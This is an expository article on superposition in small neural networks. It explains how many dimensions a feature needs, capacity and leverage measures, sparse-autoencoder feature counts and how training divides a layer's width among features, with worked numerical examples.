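# How Many Dimensions a Small Neural Network Needs to Represent an Interpretable Feature, and What This Costs in Accuracy

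## Features, directions and the width of a layer

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers it receives. This list is called the layer's activation vector. Its length is the layer's width, m, which the designer fixes before training. A layer of width 512 produces 512 numbers for every input.

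The numbers in a layer carry information about properties of the input, called features, such as whether a text is in French or a picture contains a dog. A language model plausibly needs far more features than any of its layers has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, therefore study how much of a layer one feature takes up and how much accuracy a network loses when it represents many features in a narrow layer.

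### Neurons, channels and directions

A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper behind most later work on this subject, reserves the word for layers whose coordinates are special, usually because an activation function, a fixed nonlinear rule, acts on each coordinate separately. The common one here is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Some vectors, such as word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), pass through no such rule. An engineer could apply any invertible linear map to those vectors and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything.

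Counting coordinates is more complicated in image networks, because they repeat the same calculation at every position in the picture. *Feature Visualization*, an article on the site Distill, gives each neuron a position (x, y) and an index z, and defines a channel as all the neurons with the same z. A channel that detects curves detects them everywhere in the image, so it makes sense to count it as one coordinate.

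Most of the theory rests on a simple additive model. Feature i has a value fᵢ, which is 0 when the feature is absent, and a fixed direction wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

Suppose that m = 2 and that "in French" has direction (1, 0) and "about cooking" has direction (0.6, 0.8). A French recipe then gives h = (1.6, 0.8), and an English recipe gives (0.6, 0.8). The features can be very complicated functions of the text. As Elhage and colleagues point out, only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

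The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version is probably wrong. The survey lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models lay out in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and some other concepts also need more than one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear and cleanly separated "almost certainly false" for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, but grants that a direction approximates many features well.

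The weak version has the opposite problem, since hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. In a small model of the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations could separate black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used the same activations to classify stones as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

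### Reading a feature back

A feature is of little use to later layers if they cannot recover its value. A readout is a rule that estimates feature values from h. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of h's coordinates and adds a constant. A ReLU readout does the same and then applies a ReLU, as an ordinary next layer does. More powerful readouts search for the sparsest set of features that can explain h, but a single layer cannot do this.

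For a linear readout with weights vᵢ, and leaving the constant aside, the estimate splits into two parts:

⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference, which is the contribution of all the other features.

Directions can overlap without causing interference. The French and cooking directions above have an inner product of 0.6, yet the weights (1, −0.75) recover "in French" exactly and (0, 1.25) recover "about cooking" exactly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) conclude from a similar pair that the readout for one feature has to be close to perpendicular to the directions of the others. This is easy to arrange for two features in two dimensions, but a third feature that points in a new direction makes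 it impossible, because no nonzero vector in a plane is perpendicular to two different directions. Whenever features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, and if the features vary independently, a linear readout cannot recover them all exactly.

To score a readout, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use the coefficient of determination, R². For feature i it is

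R²ᵢ = 1 − (expected squared error of the estimate) / (variance of fᵢ)

A perfect readout has an R² of 1, and a readout that always outputs the feature's mean has an R² of 0. Dividing the squared error by the variance matters a lot for rare features. If a feature is active on one input in a hundred, a readout that always outputs "absent" has an expected squared error of only 0.01, but its R² is slightly below 0.

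### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores features along overlapping directions and a readout can still recover their values. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and one readout must reach a chosen R² for all of them. The French and cooking pair meets both conditions, so the definition does not require a shortage of dimensions, though such a shortage is what makes superposition interesting.

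Polysemantic neurons can appear without any overlap at all. Take two features and two neurons, and let each feature have a neuron of its own, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activations become

h₁ = 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and h₂ = 0.71(f₁ + f₂)

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular. The sum 0.71(h₁ + h₂) recovers f₁, the difference 0.71(h₂ − h₁) recovers f₂, and R² is 1 for each. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this case beside one where the feature directions do overlap, and the neurons look equally mixed in both.

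Rotation is one of three explanations that Bereska and Gavves consider. The others are superposition and redundancy, in which noise during training leads a network to spread one feature over several neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model. They also warn about the raw observations, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look like a coherent group about as often as those for a real neuron. A list of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds more features than dimensions. The evidence has to come from the directions themselves and from how well a readout recovers the values.

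### Two features in one dimension

The smallest layer in which features outnumber dimensions has one dimension and two features, and Shi and colleagues work it out exactly. Each feature is independently active (equal to 1) with probability p, and is otherwise 0. The first feature, f₁, has direction +1 and the second, f₂, has direction −1, so the layer's single number is h = f₁ − f₂.

The ReLU readout takes ReLU(h) as its estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as its estimate of f₂. The best linear readout is p + h/2 for the first feature and p − h/2 for the second. At p = 0.1 there are four cases:

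| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ | Best linear estimates of f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| first only | 0.09 | +1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, −0.4 |
| second only | 0.09 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| both | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active. Its output for each feature is then off by 1. This happens on one input in a hundred, so the expected squared error is 0.01 per feature and 0.02 in total. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and treating the second as always absent would instead produce a squared error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, or 0.1 on average. In general, the expected squared error is 2p² when the features share the dimension and p when one is dropped, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2.

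This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing because it assumes a readout of 0 for a dropped feature. Using the feature's mean, 0.1, instead reduces the error from dropping it from 0.1 to 0.09. The break-even point then moves from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature still produces more than four times as much error as sharing.

Each feature has variance p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the ReLU readout reaches an R² of 1 − 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.89 for both. In general, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and falls to 0 at p = 1/2.

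The linear readout does much worse. It is slightly wrong in every row of the table, and its expected squared error is 0.045 per feature, exactly half the variance, for an R² of 0.5. The total error over both features is 0.09, the same as dropping one feature and guessing its mean. With a linear readout, sharing a dimension therefore splits the error between the features without reducing the total. Making the features rarer does not help, because each feature contributes half the variance of h whatever p is, and a linear function of h cannot separate the two contributions.

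Sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active, helps the ReLU readout but not the linear one because they fail on different inputs. When only the second feature is active, it makes the linear estimate of the first negative instead of 0. This error shrinks no faster than the variance as features become rarer. The ReLU sets negative estimates to 0, so errors remain only when both features are active, and the probability of that, p², shrinks much faster. This works only if features are never negative. If f₁ could also be −1, then h = −1 could come from either feature, and the ReLU would wrongly set the estimate to 0 when it came from f₁.

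Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on activations to test whether a concept is present. Shi and colleagues warn that a poor score from a linear probe does not mean the feature is absent, because here such a probe recovers only half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost completely.

The numbers also assume that the two features occur independently. The ReLU readout would make no errors if they never occurred together, but if they always did, h would be 0 on every input and both features would be lost. Overlap between directions can even help when it matches the correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to appear together ended up with related directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When the correlations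 are so strong that the data vary in only m dimensions, a linear readout can recover every feature, however many there are.

### Three questions behind the word "capacity"

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that people confuse when they discuss capacity. Three questions matter for how many dimensions a feature needs, and each has a different answer in the example of two features in one dimension.

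Scherlis and colleagues define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it uses, a number between 0 and 1 that they compute from the overlaps between directions. In the example, each feature has a capacity of one half. The calculation doesn't involve p or the readout, so the capacity is the same at p = 0.01, where the ReLU readout is nearly perfect, as at p = 1/2, where it is useless.

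The number of features that fit in a given width depends on the readout, how many features are active at once and how much error is tolerable. If R² must be at least 0.9, two features fit into one dimension with a ReLU readout only when p is at most 1/11 (about 0.091), so p = 0.1 is slightly too high. With a linear readout and the same threshold, only one feature fits. Garg and colleagues accordingly distinguish features that enter the activations linearly from features that a linear readout can also recover, which generally requires a wider layer.

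Reconstruction error does not determine how much accuracy a network loses on its actual task when it stores features compactly. In the example, the squared error is 0.02 regardless of what the next layer has to compute. A next layer that needs only the difference f₁ − f₂ loses nothing, because h is that difference, but one that has to detect when both features are active cannot do so, because h is 0 both in that case and when neither is active. In trained networks, reconstruction error is even less closely related to accuracy because, as Shi and colleagues note, a later layer may use a feature without ever reconstructing its value to any set precision. The loss in accuracy can therefore be measured only on the task itself.

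## Measuring the share of a dimension that each feature takes

Scherlis and colleagues compute the capacity of feature i from the inner products between its direction wᵢ and the directions of all the features in the layer, wᵢ included:

Cᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, wᵢ⟩² / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator, and the other terms are squares, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, and any overlap lowers it. If the layer drops a feature, wᵢ is zero and the fraction becomes 0/0, which Scherlis and colleagues set to 0.

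The formula depends only on lengths and angles, so rotating all the directions together does not change the capacities. For example, the 45-degree rotation that made two neurons polysemantic in the previous section leaves both capacities at 1.

Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". They write it as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ, and ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. As Shi and colleagues point out, multiplying the top and bottom by ‖wᵢ‖² turns Dᵢ into Cᵢ.

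The capacities are easy to work out for symmetrical arrangements of unit-length directions. Elhage and colleagues found all four of these in small networks that they trained:

| Arrangement | Width | Inner products with the other directions | Capacity of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 2/4) = 2/3 | 2 |
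| Tetrahedron | 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 | 2 |

In every row the capacities add up to the width, which is the largest total possible. Other arrangements can give a smaller total. Features can also get unequal shares. In a one-dimensional layer where two features have directions 2 and −1, their capacities are 0.8 and 0.2, because the feature with the longer direction contributes more to the number they share.

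### Capacity as the accuracy of a linear readout

Capacity also measures how well one particular linear readout works. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's own direction:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ

The covariance of this number with fᵢ is ⟨wᵢ, wᵢ⟩, since the other features are uncorrelated with fᵢ. The number's variance is Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩². The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which equals Cᵢ. This is also the readout's R² after fitting a scale and a constant.

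In the triangle, for example, reading the first feature along its own direction gives f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2. This estimate has an error variance of 1/2 and an R² of 1/2. Multiplying it by 2/3 reduces the error variance to 1/3 and raises R² to 2/3, which equals the feature's capacity. For the same reason, the best linear readout of the opposite pair had an R² of 0.5 at every activation probability.

The assumption of equal variance matters in practice because some features are much rarer than others. If two features are represented in opposite directions, and one is active on 10% of inputs and the other on 1%, their variances are 0.09 and 0.0099. The formula gives both a capacity of 1/2, but the best linear readout reaches an R² of about 0.90 for the common feature and 0.10 for the rare one. Multiplying each direction by its feature's standard deviation before applying the formula makes the capacities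 equal these R² values. Correlations between features are harder to deal with because this kind of rescaling doesn't remove them.

### Leverage and the best linear readout

A feature's own direction is often a poor readout. The French and cooking directions from the previous section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74, although a linear readout can recover both features without error. Overlap between the directions lowers capacity even when a better readout would avoid the resulting error.

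The leverage score corrects for this. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that it has m rows and d columns. The leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

Geometrically, the leverage of feature i is the squared length of wᵢ after the layer is stretched so that the directions spread evenly over all its dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proposed leverage as an alternative definition of capacity in an appendix. They suspected that it corresponds to the best linear readout but had not checked the mathematics.

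Their guess was right. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove that, among linear readouts that give feature i a weight of 1, the smallest total squared weight on the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1. (They credit the optimization to a signal-processing result of 1969.) If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the output of the readout that attains this minimum has a variance of 1/hᵢ, of which 1 comes from feature i. Its squared correlation with the feature is therefore hᵢ, which is the R² of the best linear readout.

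The leverages add up to the rank of W, which is the number of dimensions that the directions span. If the directions span the whole layer, the sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W. Moving Wᵀ from the front of this product to the end does not change the trace, and it gives (WWᵀ)⁻¹WWᵀ. This is the m × m identity matrix, so the sum is m. If the directions span fewer dimensions, a generalized inverse replaces the ordinary one, and the sum is still the rank of W.

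This also explains the limit on total capacity. Reading along wᵢ is one of many linear readouts and can do no better than the best one, so Cᵢ is at most hᵢ. Summing this bound over all features shows that total capacity is at most the rank of W, which is at most m.

Three features in a plane show the difference between the two measures. Let the directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, so that the third lies halfway between the others. The inner products are 0 between the first two directions and 1/√2 between the third and each of the others. The capacities are

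- C₁ = C₂ = 1/(1 + 0 + 1/2) = 2/3
- C₃ = 1/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1/2

and they add up to 11/6, a little less than 2. For the leverages, WWᵀ has 3/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it, and its inverse has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. This gives

- h₁ = h₂ = 3/4
- h₃ = (3/4 + 3/4 − 1/2)/2 = 1/2

with a sum of exactly 2.

The first feature gains because its best readout tilts away from the third direction. Reading along (1, 0) gives f₁ + 0.71f₃, with an interference variance of 1/2. The weights (1, −1/3) give f₁ − 0.33f₂ + 0.47f₃. This adds some variance from the second feature but removes more from the third, so the total interference variance falls to 1/3. The third feature gains nothing, because its own direction is already its best readout.

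Total capacity reaches the rank only when this is true of every feature. Scherlis and colleagues prove that it happens when the features fall into mutually perpendicular groups and the directions within each group spread evenly, as in a triangle or pentagon.

Leverage, in turn, does not account for noise. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Both leverages are 1, since the weights (0, 100) recover the second feature exactly, but these weights also multiply any disturbance in the second coordinate by 100. If the 0.01 shrinks to 0, both leverages drop from 1 to 1/2. The capacities stay close to 1/2 throughout, which arguably describes two nearly identical directions better. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition is more useful in realistic models.

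### Nonlinear readouts, bits and use

Neither measure predicts how well a nonlinear readout works. For example, changing the sign of an overlap can affect a ReLU readout, but it leaves both measures unchanged. In a one-dimensional layer, two features with directions +1 and −1 each have a capacity and a leverage of 1/2, and so do two features with directions +1 and +1. If each feature is independently active with probability 0.1, the ReLU readout of the opposite pair reaches an R² of about 0.89, as the previous section showed. With the other pair, h = f₁ + f₂, so when h is 1 either feature could be the active one, and no readout can exceed an R² of 1/2.

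A ReLU readout of the triangle, like that of the opposite pair, makes errors only when features occur together. Shi and colleagues show that it recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its positive value. When all three features are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is when no feature is active. Each feature's capacity is 2/3 whether one feature is active or all three are.

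A feature's capacity measures its share of a dimension, not how much information it carries. Suppose that each of a layer's m coordinates lies between −R and R, and that later layers can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least δ. Shi and colleagues give m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits as the upper limit on what such a layer can store. One coordinate with 256 distinguishable values can therefore hold 8 bits. A feature that has this coordinate to itself has a capacity of 1 whether it takes all 256 values or only the values "present" and "absent".

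With enough precision, a readout can perfectly recover even a feature with very small capacity. For example, one number can store three yes-or-no features with directions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives them capacities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. The features are the binary digits of that number, so a readout that extracts the digits makes no errors, even on the feature that takes up less than 5% of the dimension. A linear readout could not do this. The smallest step between stored values is 1/8, so noise larger than 1/16 would cause mistakes.

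Capacity depends only on the directions in which a layer represents features. Setting all the later weights that respond to a feature to zero would leave its capacity unchanged, even though the network could no longer use the feature. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change or remove it and observe the output.

### Counting features when the directions are unknown

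In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can read their directions off the weights. In an ordinary trained network, they must estimate both. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations from one layer. It turns each activation vector h into a longer list of nonnegative numbers zᵢ, then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its zᵢ. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ·Σzᵢ, which pushes most of the numbers to 0. The learned directions form a dictionary, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a feature of the original network.

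Borobia and colleagues used dictionaries to compute leverages, working with 24 released autoencoder dictionaries and 16 released weight matrices from the feedforward blocks of a language model. These matrices had between 4.5 and 85.3 directions per dimension. Since leverages add up to the width, average leverage ranged from about 0.22 down to 0.012. At 85.3 directions per dimension, the best linear readout would recover only about 1% of the variance of a typical feature if all features were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Dictionaries this large make sense only because few features are active at once and the encoder is nonlinear.

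Leverage was less evenly spread in all 40 matrices than in random matrices of the same shape. As a result, average interference under the best linear readout was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum possible for that shape, compared with at most 0.05% for the random matrices. Borobia and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized copy of one model, and the excess was at most 0.7% in all ten layers they compared. They conclude that the unevenness comes from what the original model learned rather than from the fitting procedure.

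Leverage cannot reveal how many features a layer has, because it adds up to the width for any dictionary that spans the layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead derive a count from how much the layer uses each dictionary feature. They run the autoencoder on many inputs, add up the values of each zᵢ, and divide by the total over all dictionary features. This gives feature i a share qᵢ of the layer's activity. They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided, and take its exponential:

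H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ and F = e^H

F is the number of effective features, and F/m is the number per neuron, where m is the number of neurons. Four dictionary features with equal shares give F = 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F drops to about 2.6, so a rare or weak feature adds less to the count than a common, strong one. In image networks, Bereska and colleagues treat each position as a separate sample, so m is the number of channels.

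They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference, and F/m > 1 as superposition. This is hard to accept literally, because a linear readout needs four dimensions to recover four independently varying features exactly, however unequal their shares, yet F for four such features can be 2.6. It is safer to treat F as an index of how many features share the layer's activity.

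Bereska and colleagues tested F on toy models by training 100 small networks that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, with feature sparsity varying from almost none to almost total. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 dictionary features on the activations alone. The counts from the autoencoders correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. This is good evidence that F ranks layers correctly, but the correlation would be just as high if every count were double what it should be.

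A second experiment gives better evidence about the absolute value of F. It used transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights. F was about 12 for a program that reverses a sequence, although the model had 45 dimensions, and about 10 for one that sorts a sequence. Bereska and colleagues then compressed the models into progressively fewer dimensions. F/m rose to about 1 and stayed there, with further compression reducing F along with the width until performance eventually collapsed. F therefore came close to the width that these models needed. Bereska and colleagues suspect that this worked because such programs, unlike language models, use their features on almost every input, which leaves little room for superposition.

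The numbers for language models are much less certain. Bereska and colleagues applied ready-made dictionaries of 32,768 features to Pythia-70M, a small language model with a width of 512. In the feedforward block of layer 1, about 21,000 dictionary features were active at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this block (11 per neuron), but a figure caption gives 10,000 (about 20 per neuron).

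Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings, not as a literal count. In one such comparison, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half in small networks, most sharply in narrow ones. They propose that dropout causes redundancy, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.

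### The effect of dictionary size

Identical settings are necessary because the count can depend on the size of the dictionary. If a larger dictionary splits every feature into two equally used halves, the entropy rises by ln 2 and F doubles, although the network has not changed.

Bereska and colleagues tested how serious this is in a network with 64 hidden neurons that computes parities (whether a group of bits contains an odd number of 1s). They varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the hidden layer's width. As the dictionary grew, F leveled off when the sparsity penalty λ was 0.1 or more, but kept growing over the whole range when λ was 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The count is therefore stable only within a range of penalties, which researchers have to find for each network.

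Larger dictionaries contain new features as well as split versions of the features in smaller ones. Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with a width of 768. They called a feature novel if its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in a smaller dictionary. They estimated that about 35% of a larger dictionary's features were novel and that the other 65% repeated or split features of the smaller one.

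To check that the novel features carried new information, Bussmann and Leask inserted features from the dictionary of size 1,536 into the one of size 768, one at a time. Of the 657 novel features, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no close counterpart. Most of the 879 other features increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already contained their information. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees) is somewhat arbitrary, and a different cutoff would change the percentages.

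These results raise the question of whether a layer has a definite number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which it does. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of directions from a fixed set of M "atomic" features, with at most K of them active on any input. The directions must also be different enough that small combinations of them never nearly cancel, and the inputs must be varied enough to cover every combination of K features.

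Under these assumptions, no dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly can use fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M features can be exact, but it must use at least 2K features on some inputs. If M were 10,000 and K were 50, removing a single feature would raise the maximum number per input from 50 to at least 100. Peng and colleagues compare this to a vocabulary that has a word for "tree beside a sidewalk" but none for "tree". To describe a tree on its own, a speaker would have to combine that word with another meaning "no sidewalk". A count of features is therefore meaningful only together with a limit on how many may be active at once.

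For real dictionaries, which are inexact and usually too small, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary with the right K should find the most common atomic features first and keep them as it grows. They tested this on two large models that turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cutoff of 0.7. We would expect far fewer matches if larger dictionaries only split features more finely. However, the other 30% had no lasting match, and the result does not establish that atomic features exist.

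The experiments also suggest that some splitting comes from allowing too few active features. In a dictionary of size 512, one feature responded to the prefix "a" and was active on 96% of the inputs with the prefix "ab". At size 2,048, the closest feature was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead. A general "a" feature returned in the largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues had allowed only 32 active features per input in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in every dictionary, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They do not estimate M for either model, though they expect it to be very large.

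## How training divides a limited width among features

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the error of its outputs. The feature directions depend on those weights, so training also settles how much capacity each feature gets. Scherlis and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. A layer of width m has a total capacity of at most m, each feature can use between 0 and 1 of it, and the best allocation is the one with the lowest loss:

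minimize L(C₁, …, C_d) subject to 0 ≤ Cᵢ ≤ 1 and C₁ + … + C_d ≤ m

L(C₁, …, C_d) is the lowest loss that any set of directions with those capacities can reach. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss, so the best allocation uses the whole budget. They prove that directions exist for every allocation that adds up to m and gives no feature more than 1.

### The allocation rule

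The marginal value of feature i, vᵢ = −∂L/∂Cᵢ, is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature's capacity grows. Moving a small amount of capacity ε from feature i to feature j changes the loss by ε(vᵢ − vⱼ). At the best allocation, no such move can lower the loss.

If both features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, capacity can move in either direction, so their marginal values must be equal. This common value acts as a price for capacity. A feature that already has a full dimension can't take any more, so its marginal value may lie above the price. A dropped feature has nothing to give up, so its marginal value may lie below it. The complete rule is

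- Cᵢ = 0: marginal value at or below the price
- 0 < Cᵢ < 1: marginal value equal to the price
- Cᵢ = 1: marginal value at or above the price

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Suppose one dimension is available for two identical features, and giving either feature capacity C reduces the loss by √C. Equal increases in a feature's capacity then reduce the loss by less and less. Splitting the dimension equally reduces the loss by 2√0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving it all to one feature reduces the loss by 1, so sharing is better.

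Now suppose that the reduction is C², so that each equal increase in C reduces the loss by more than the one before. An equal split reduces the loss by 0.5, and giving everything to one feature reduces it by 1. The marginal values are again equal at the even split, but that split reduces the loss less than any other division of the dimension. After any small transfer from one feature to the other, a further transfer in the same direction reduces the loss more, and this continues until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none. With increasing returns, every feature therefore ends up with C equal to 0 or 1.

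### A model with an exact solution

To get actual curves, Scherlis and colleagues study a small network that computes a weighted sum of squares. Its features are independent, can be positive or negative, and have mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output is Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, each of which squares its input, and it adds up the squares and a constant. Multiplying out the squares gives the network's output:

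Σᵢ nᵢfᵢ² + Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fᵢfⱼ + constant

where nᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − aᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The symbol κ stands for kurtosis, which for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a variable that is usually near 0 but occasionally large, as sparse features often are. If a feature is active with probability p and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed over an interval centered at 0, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which is 3 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.2.

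The first sum in the loss penalizes wrong coefficients on the squares. Since fᵢ² has a variance of κ − 1, these errors add more to the loss as kurtosis rises. The second sum penalizes interference, meaning products fᵢfⱼ that appear in the output but not in the correct answer. Their variance is 1 at any kurtosis. High kurtosis therefore makes it worthwhile to represent more features despite the interference.

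By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). The loss then splits into a separate term for each feature:

L = Σᵢ [(κ − 1)(nᵢ − aᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Differentiating with respect to Cᵢ gives a marginal value of 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². The best length for a given capacity satisfies

nᵢ/Cᵢ = (κ − 1)aᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

The threshold at κ = 3 comes from the ratio's denominator. At that value, the ratio doesn't depend on Cᵢ. When κ is above 3, the ratio falls as Cᵢ grows, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. When κ is below 3, the ratio rises as Cᵢ grows, and the m most important features get one dimension each.

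All features that share dimensions must have the same ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ. Call it λ (it has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty of an autoencoder). The marginal value is then 2λ², so λ measures the price of capacity. Solving for Cᵢ gives the allocation formula:

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)aᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3)

If the result is below 0, the feature gets a capacity of 0, and if it is above 1, the feature gets 1. λ takes the value that makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets no capacity if its importance is at most 2λ/(κ − 1) and a full dimension if its importance is at least λ. At κ = 9, for example, features with importances between λ/4 and λ share dimensions.

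### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose that six features with κ = 9 have to fit into three dimensions. If all have importance 1, each gets (8/λ − 2)/6. Six of these must add up to 3, so λ = 1.6 and each feature gets half a dimension. The formulas also give the loss of this arrangement and of the alternative, in which three features get a full dimension and three get nothing:

| Kurtosis κ | Loss if all six get 1/2 | Loss if three get 1 and three get 0 |
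|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 24 |

At κ = 9, sharing avoids more than half of the loss. At κ = 2 it makes things worse.

Now raise the importance of the first feature to 1.5. The importances add up to 6.5, which raises λ to about 1.73. The first feature gets about 0.82 of a dimension and each of the others about 0.44. A feature that is 50% more important thus gets nearly twice the capacity. The full range looks like this:

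| Importance of the first feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

Above 1.82, raising the first feature's importance has no further effect, because it already has a dimension to itself and the other five share the remaining two. As κ falls toward 3, the two cutoffs converge on 1. In that limit, the first feature jumps from no dimension to a full one when its importance passes that of the others.

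Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks on this task, including versions where the target and the neurons both used other nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU. They found the same general pattern, in which the capacity given to dense features jumped sharply between 0 and 1, while the capacity given to sparse features changed more smoothly through the values in between.

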